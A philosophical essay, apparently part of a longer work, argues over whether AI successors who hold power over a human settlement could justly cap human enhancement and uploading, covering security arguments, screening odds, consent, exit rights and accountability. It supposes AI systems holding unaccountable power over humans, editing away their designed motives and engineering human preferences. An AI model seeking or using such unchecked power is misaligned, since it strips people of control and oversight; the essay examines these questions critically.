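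The AI successors might still fear losing power to enhanced humans. Humans have a similar fear about AIs, and *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that small steps in AI development could endanger humanity. A commenter on the paper argues that humans need not be worse off if AIs gain relative power, because both sides can benefit from peaceful trade. He compares AIs to children, who most people think should grow into independent adults and pursue their own goals as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully. If humans ought to accept this argument, AI successors ought to accept it too when enhanced humans are catching up with them.

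### The dilemma about who counts as human

Apart from the prevention of harm, most of these reasons treat a cap as part of the arrangement between humanity and its successors. Humanity gets land, energy and freedom, and in return stays within bounds. Any cap of this kind faces a dilemma:

1. A resident who passed the limit would either still be human or no longer be human.
2. If she would still be human, the cap stops humanity from developing as it chooses, which the AI successors promised to allow.
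3. If she would no longer be human, the cap does not settle how humanity lives within its own share. It settles who may join the most capable beings, and it keeps people out because they began as humans.
4. So the cap either breaks the promise or excludes people because of their origin.

The AI successors may say that a woman who takes the upgrade would no longer be human, since their guarantee covers only humanity. That could be a reason to stop supplying her with energy after the change, but not to prevent it. A country may stop paying benefits to citizens who emigrate, but we condemn countries that shoot people for trying to leave. The woman is also still human when the AI successors refuse her the upgrade, so they would be interfering with someone they promised to leave alone.

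They could answer that they exclude nobody because of origin if they also stop building minds of their own above the limit. The group at the top would then be closed to all newcomers. That is more even-handed, but it protects those who arrived first. In 1297 the Great Council of Venice began to restrict its membership to families that already sat in it, and later generations of Venetians had no better reason to accept this than that their ancestors had been left out. (If the existing AI successors also went on improving themselves, even this appearance of equality would be gone.)

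Another possible answer is that the founders could have agreed to a cap when they signed. The AI successors would then have promised development only up to a limit, so imposing the cap would not break their word. This would largely resolve the dilemma for the founders, as long as they had a real alternative to signing. It is less convincing for residents born in the year 150, whose development would be limited by an agreement they had no part in.

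On Parfit's view of gradual change, there may be no fact about whether someone with fifty enhancements is still human. The AI successors would then have to decide the matter themselves, and their power would depend on the answer, so saying that nobody knows where humanity ends doesn't help either.

The dilemma does not defeat a cap that is a general law against something dangerous, meant to prevent harm. A promise to let people develop freely isn't a promise to let them kill their neighbours, so Step 2 fails for such a cap. The law would have to apply to everyone who posed the danger, whether or not they had ever been human.

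### Human motives with a computer's advantages

There is a serious argument that uploads would pose such a danger. Unlike the dilemma, it already circulates in online discussions of AI safety. It runs as follows:

1. An upload would have the motives of the person who was scanned, including ambition, fear and loyalty to her own friends.
2. People with human motives often harm one another, which is why every large society has courts and police.
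3. An upload could run faster than a brain, copy herself, restore herself from a backup and edit her own mind.
4. Courts and police can restrain people because nobody is far more capable than everyone else combined.
5. An upload who improved herself far enough could therefore escape all restraint, and nothing in her motives guarantees that she would behave well.

Human values would not guarantee that an upload is safe, since tyrants have human values too. A tyrant can enjoy food, love his children and want people to admire him, and still imprison his critics. Hughes said that superintelligent humans, as well as superintelligent robots, would need to be friendly, and he wanted people to work out how to keep those with vast power accountable.

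The danger would be as great for other uploads as for unenhanced people. If two uploads each double their abilities every month, and one started six months earlier, she stays 64 times as capable as the other for as long as both continue. Whoever starts first may win everything. Most people who upload will not be first, so they would have good reason to want someone to enforce a limit on all uploads.

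Screening people for bad character before they upload would leave a substantial risk. Suppose one resident in a thousand would abuse overwhelming power, which makes 50 people in a settlement of 50,000. Suppose also that the AI successors have an excellent test, with a 99% chance of catching each of these people and only a 5% chance of wrongly failing anyone else. If every resident applied, the test would turn away about 2,500 harmless people, and there would still be a 39% chance that at least one dangerous person passed. If one is enough for a catastrophe, the AI successors cannot rely on the test alone.

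The argument is a weaker defence of the AI successors' announced cap than it looks. They are a thousand times as intelligent as the best unenhanced human, so they could surely restrain someone twenty or even a hundred times as intelligent. The danger begins only where an upload could evade them, so the argument supports at most a limit somewhat below their own level, far above the cap of ten.

Even for humans enhanced nearly to the level of the AI successors, the security argument for a limit depends on how the successors are organised. If there are a million of them, some might turn criminal, and their society must have a way of dealing with that. An upload as capable as one successor would be about as dangerous as one criminal successor, and the same police could stop her. If the successors are a single mind that controls everything (Bostrom's singleton), an equal would be a rival, and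 the security argument is much stronger. But that mind would then be deciding whether to permit its only possible challenger.

### Whether the cap would bind equally capable AIs

The argument about uploads would apply to any mind with unreliable motives and overwhelming abilities. The AI successors might say that it doesn't apply to them, because their makers gave them better motives than evolution gave humans. It would indeed be safer to give great power to someone who wanted only the good of others than to an ordinary person.

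They would have to show that this is true of them. Hughes doubts that designed motives would last, because minds could edit them. He illustrates this with a cartoon in which a robot swears on Wikipedia's entry for "Honor" not to kill anyone, then goes off to edit the entry. A mind formed from centuries of human writing might also have picked up human ambition. If the founder and the built mind have the same motives and abilities, safety cannot justify a rule that stops her from going further but lets the built mind continue.

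Instead of banning the founder from passing the limit, the AI successors could offer to let her pass it if she let them make her motives as reliable as their own. This would hold both kinds of mind to the same standard. She might lose a lot, because becoming perfectly impartial could mean caring no more for her own children than for strangers, and many people would think she was no longer herself. But she could decide whether to accept the change, while the announced cap gives her no choice.

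Aguirre and others who oppose building superintelligence argue from a similar fear of minds that nobody could restrain. Anyone who shares that fear should take it seriously when AI successors express it about uploads. But a ban on superintelligence burdens the companies that wanted to build it and wrongs no superintelligent AI, since none exists, whereas a cap on human enhancement stops people who already exist from enhancing their own minds.

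### Conditions for a just cap

Suppose the AI successors withdraw the announcement and try to write a better rule. They start with dangers they can describe, and prohibit anyone without a licence from making self-spreading organisms or taking over machines that other minds run on. The prohibition covers minds of any origin, including their own new copies. They limit general intelligence only if they have evidence that nobody could enforce these prohibitions against minds above a certain level, and they set the limit at that level.

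The limit should also expire. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes a beneficial superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background and vanish when nobody needed it. The limit could likewise lapse every ten years unless the AI successors used recent evidence to make the case for renewing it. If better policing or screening had reduced the danger, the limit would rise.

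Humans should have a real part in that decision. On a panel of six AI successors and three humans, the AI successors could outvote the humans every time. The rule might instead require a majority of each group, so that the cap would lapse if most of the human members voted against it. To guard against a sudden threat, the AI successors could be allowed to impose an emergency limit alone for one year.

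Human consent would count for little if the AI successors had engineered it. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong for humans to engineer the preferences of digital minds so that they were sure to accept human privileges, and suggest considering how we would view similar treatment of human children. Most people accept that parents and schools pass on values, but would be much more uneasy about editing a child's genes to make her hold particular opinions. If the AI successors had edited the settlement's children to be content below the cap, even a unanimous vote to renew the cap would do little to justify it, because the editing would have produced the result.

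People might also be free to leave. In *Re*, a mailing list message, Yudkowsky (2001) discussed the Sysop, a superintelligence that would protect everyone and mediate between them. His correspondent Jim Fehlinger worried that it might go wrong over an eternity, and asked whether people could split off their own universe and leave the Sysop behind for good. Yudkowsky answered that a friendly superintelligence would abandon the arrangement if it were unnecessary or broke down. After a breakdown, he said, people could leave in their own lifeboat, though he thought torture and child abuse might then return.

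The same trade-off applies to the settlement. A group that left to live without a cap would have nobody to protect its weaker members, and it might return too powerful to resist. The AI successors could reduce the danger to everyone else by only letting people settle very far away, but this would not help children born into the group. The option to leave therefore protects adults better than it protects their descendants.

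### What would remain objectionable

Even a cap that met these conditions would turn away many people who would never have hurt anyone. In the screening example, the test flagged about fifty harmless people for each dangerous one it caught. For most of them the loss might be bearable, since they could still live long and interesting lives below the limit. It would be much worse for someone who was dying and could survive only as an upload. The AI successors could let her upload and run at ordinary human speed, without copies, since the security argument gives no reason to forbid that.

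If the danger appears only among minds a thousand times as intelligent as the best unenhanced human, people below the limit may be unable to judge whether the AI successors are telling the truth about it. The settlement might let a few volunteers in each generation pass the limit under supervision and ask them to examine the evidence. Everyone else would then have to trust the volunteers, who might have come to see things as the AI successors do, but that is still better than having to trust the AI successors alone.

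Pettit's objection would be the hardest to meet. On the account that Luck adopts, power is arbitrary unless effective rules and procedures reliably give the people subject to it some control over how it is used. The panel and the expiry date are rules of this kind, but nobody could stop the AI successors from abolishing them at any time, so the humans would keep their vote only as long as the AI successors chose to honour it.

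A government can break its own constitution too, but its citizens outnumber it and can refuse to work, pay or fight. The residents have no such power over successors who don't need them. Luck is not confident that even a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold this power, though he would accept one that was, despite the loss of freedom. The residents might reasonably accept a narrow cap from successors who were the right kind of agent, if the danger was real and they could find no safer way to prevent it. They would also have reason to press for an early end to the cap, because while it lasted none of them could become capable enough to make the successors keep to its terms.
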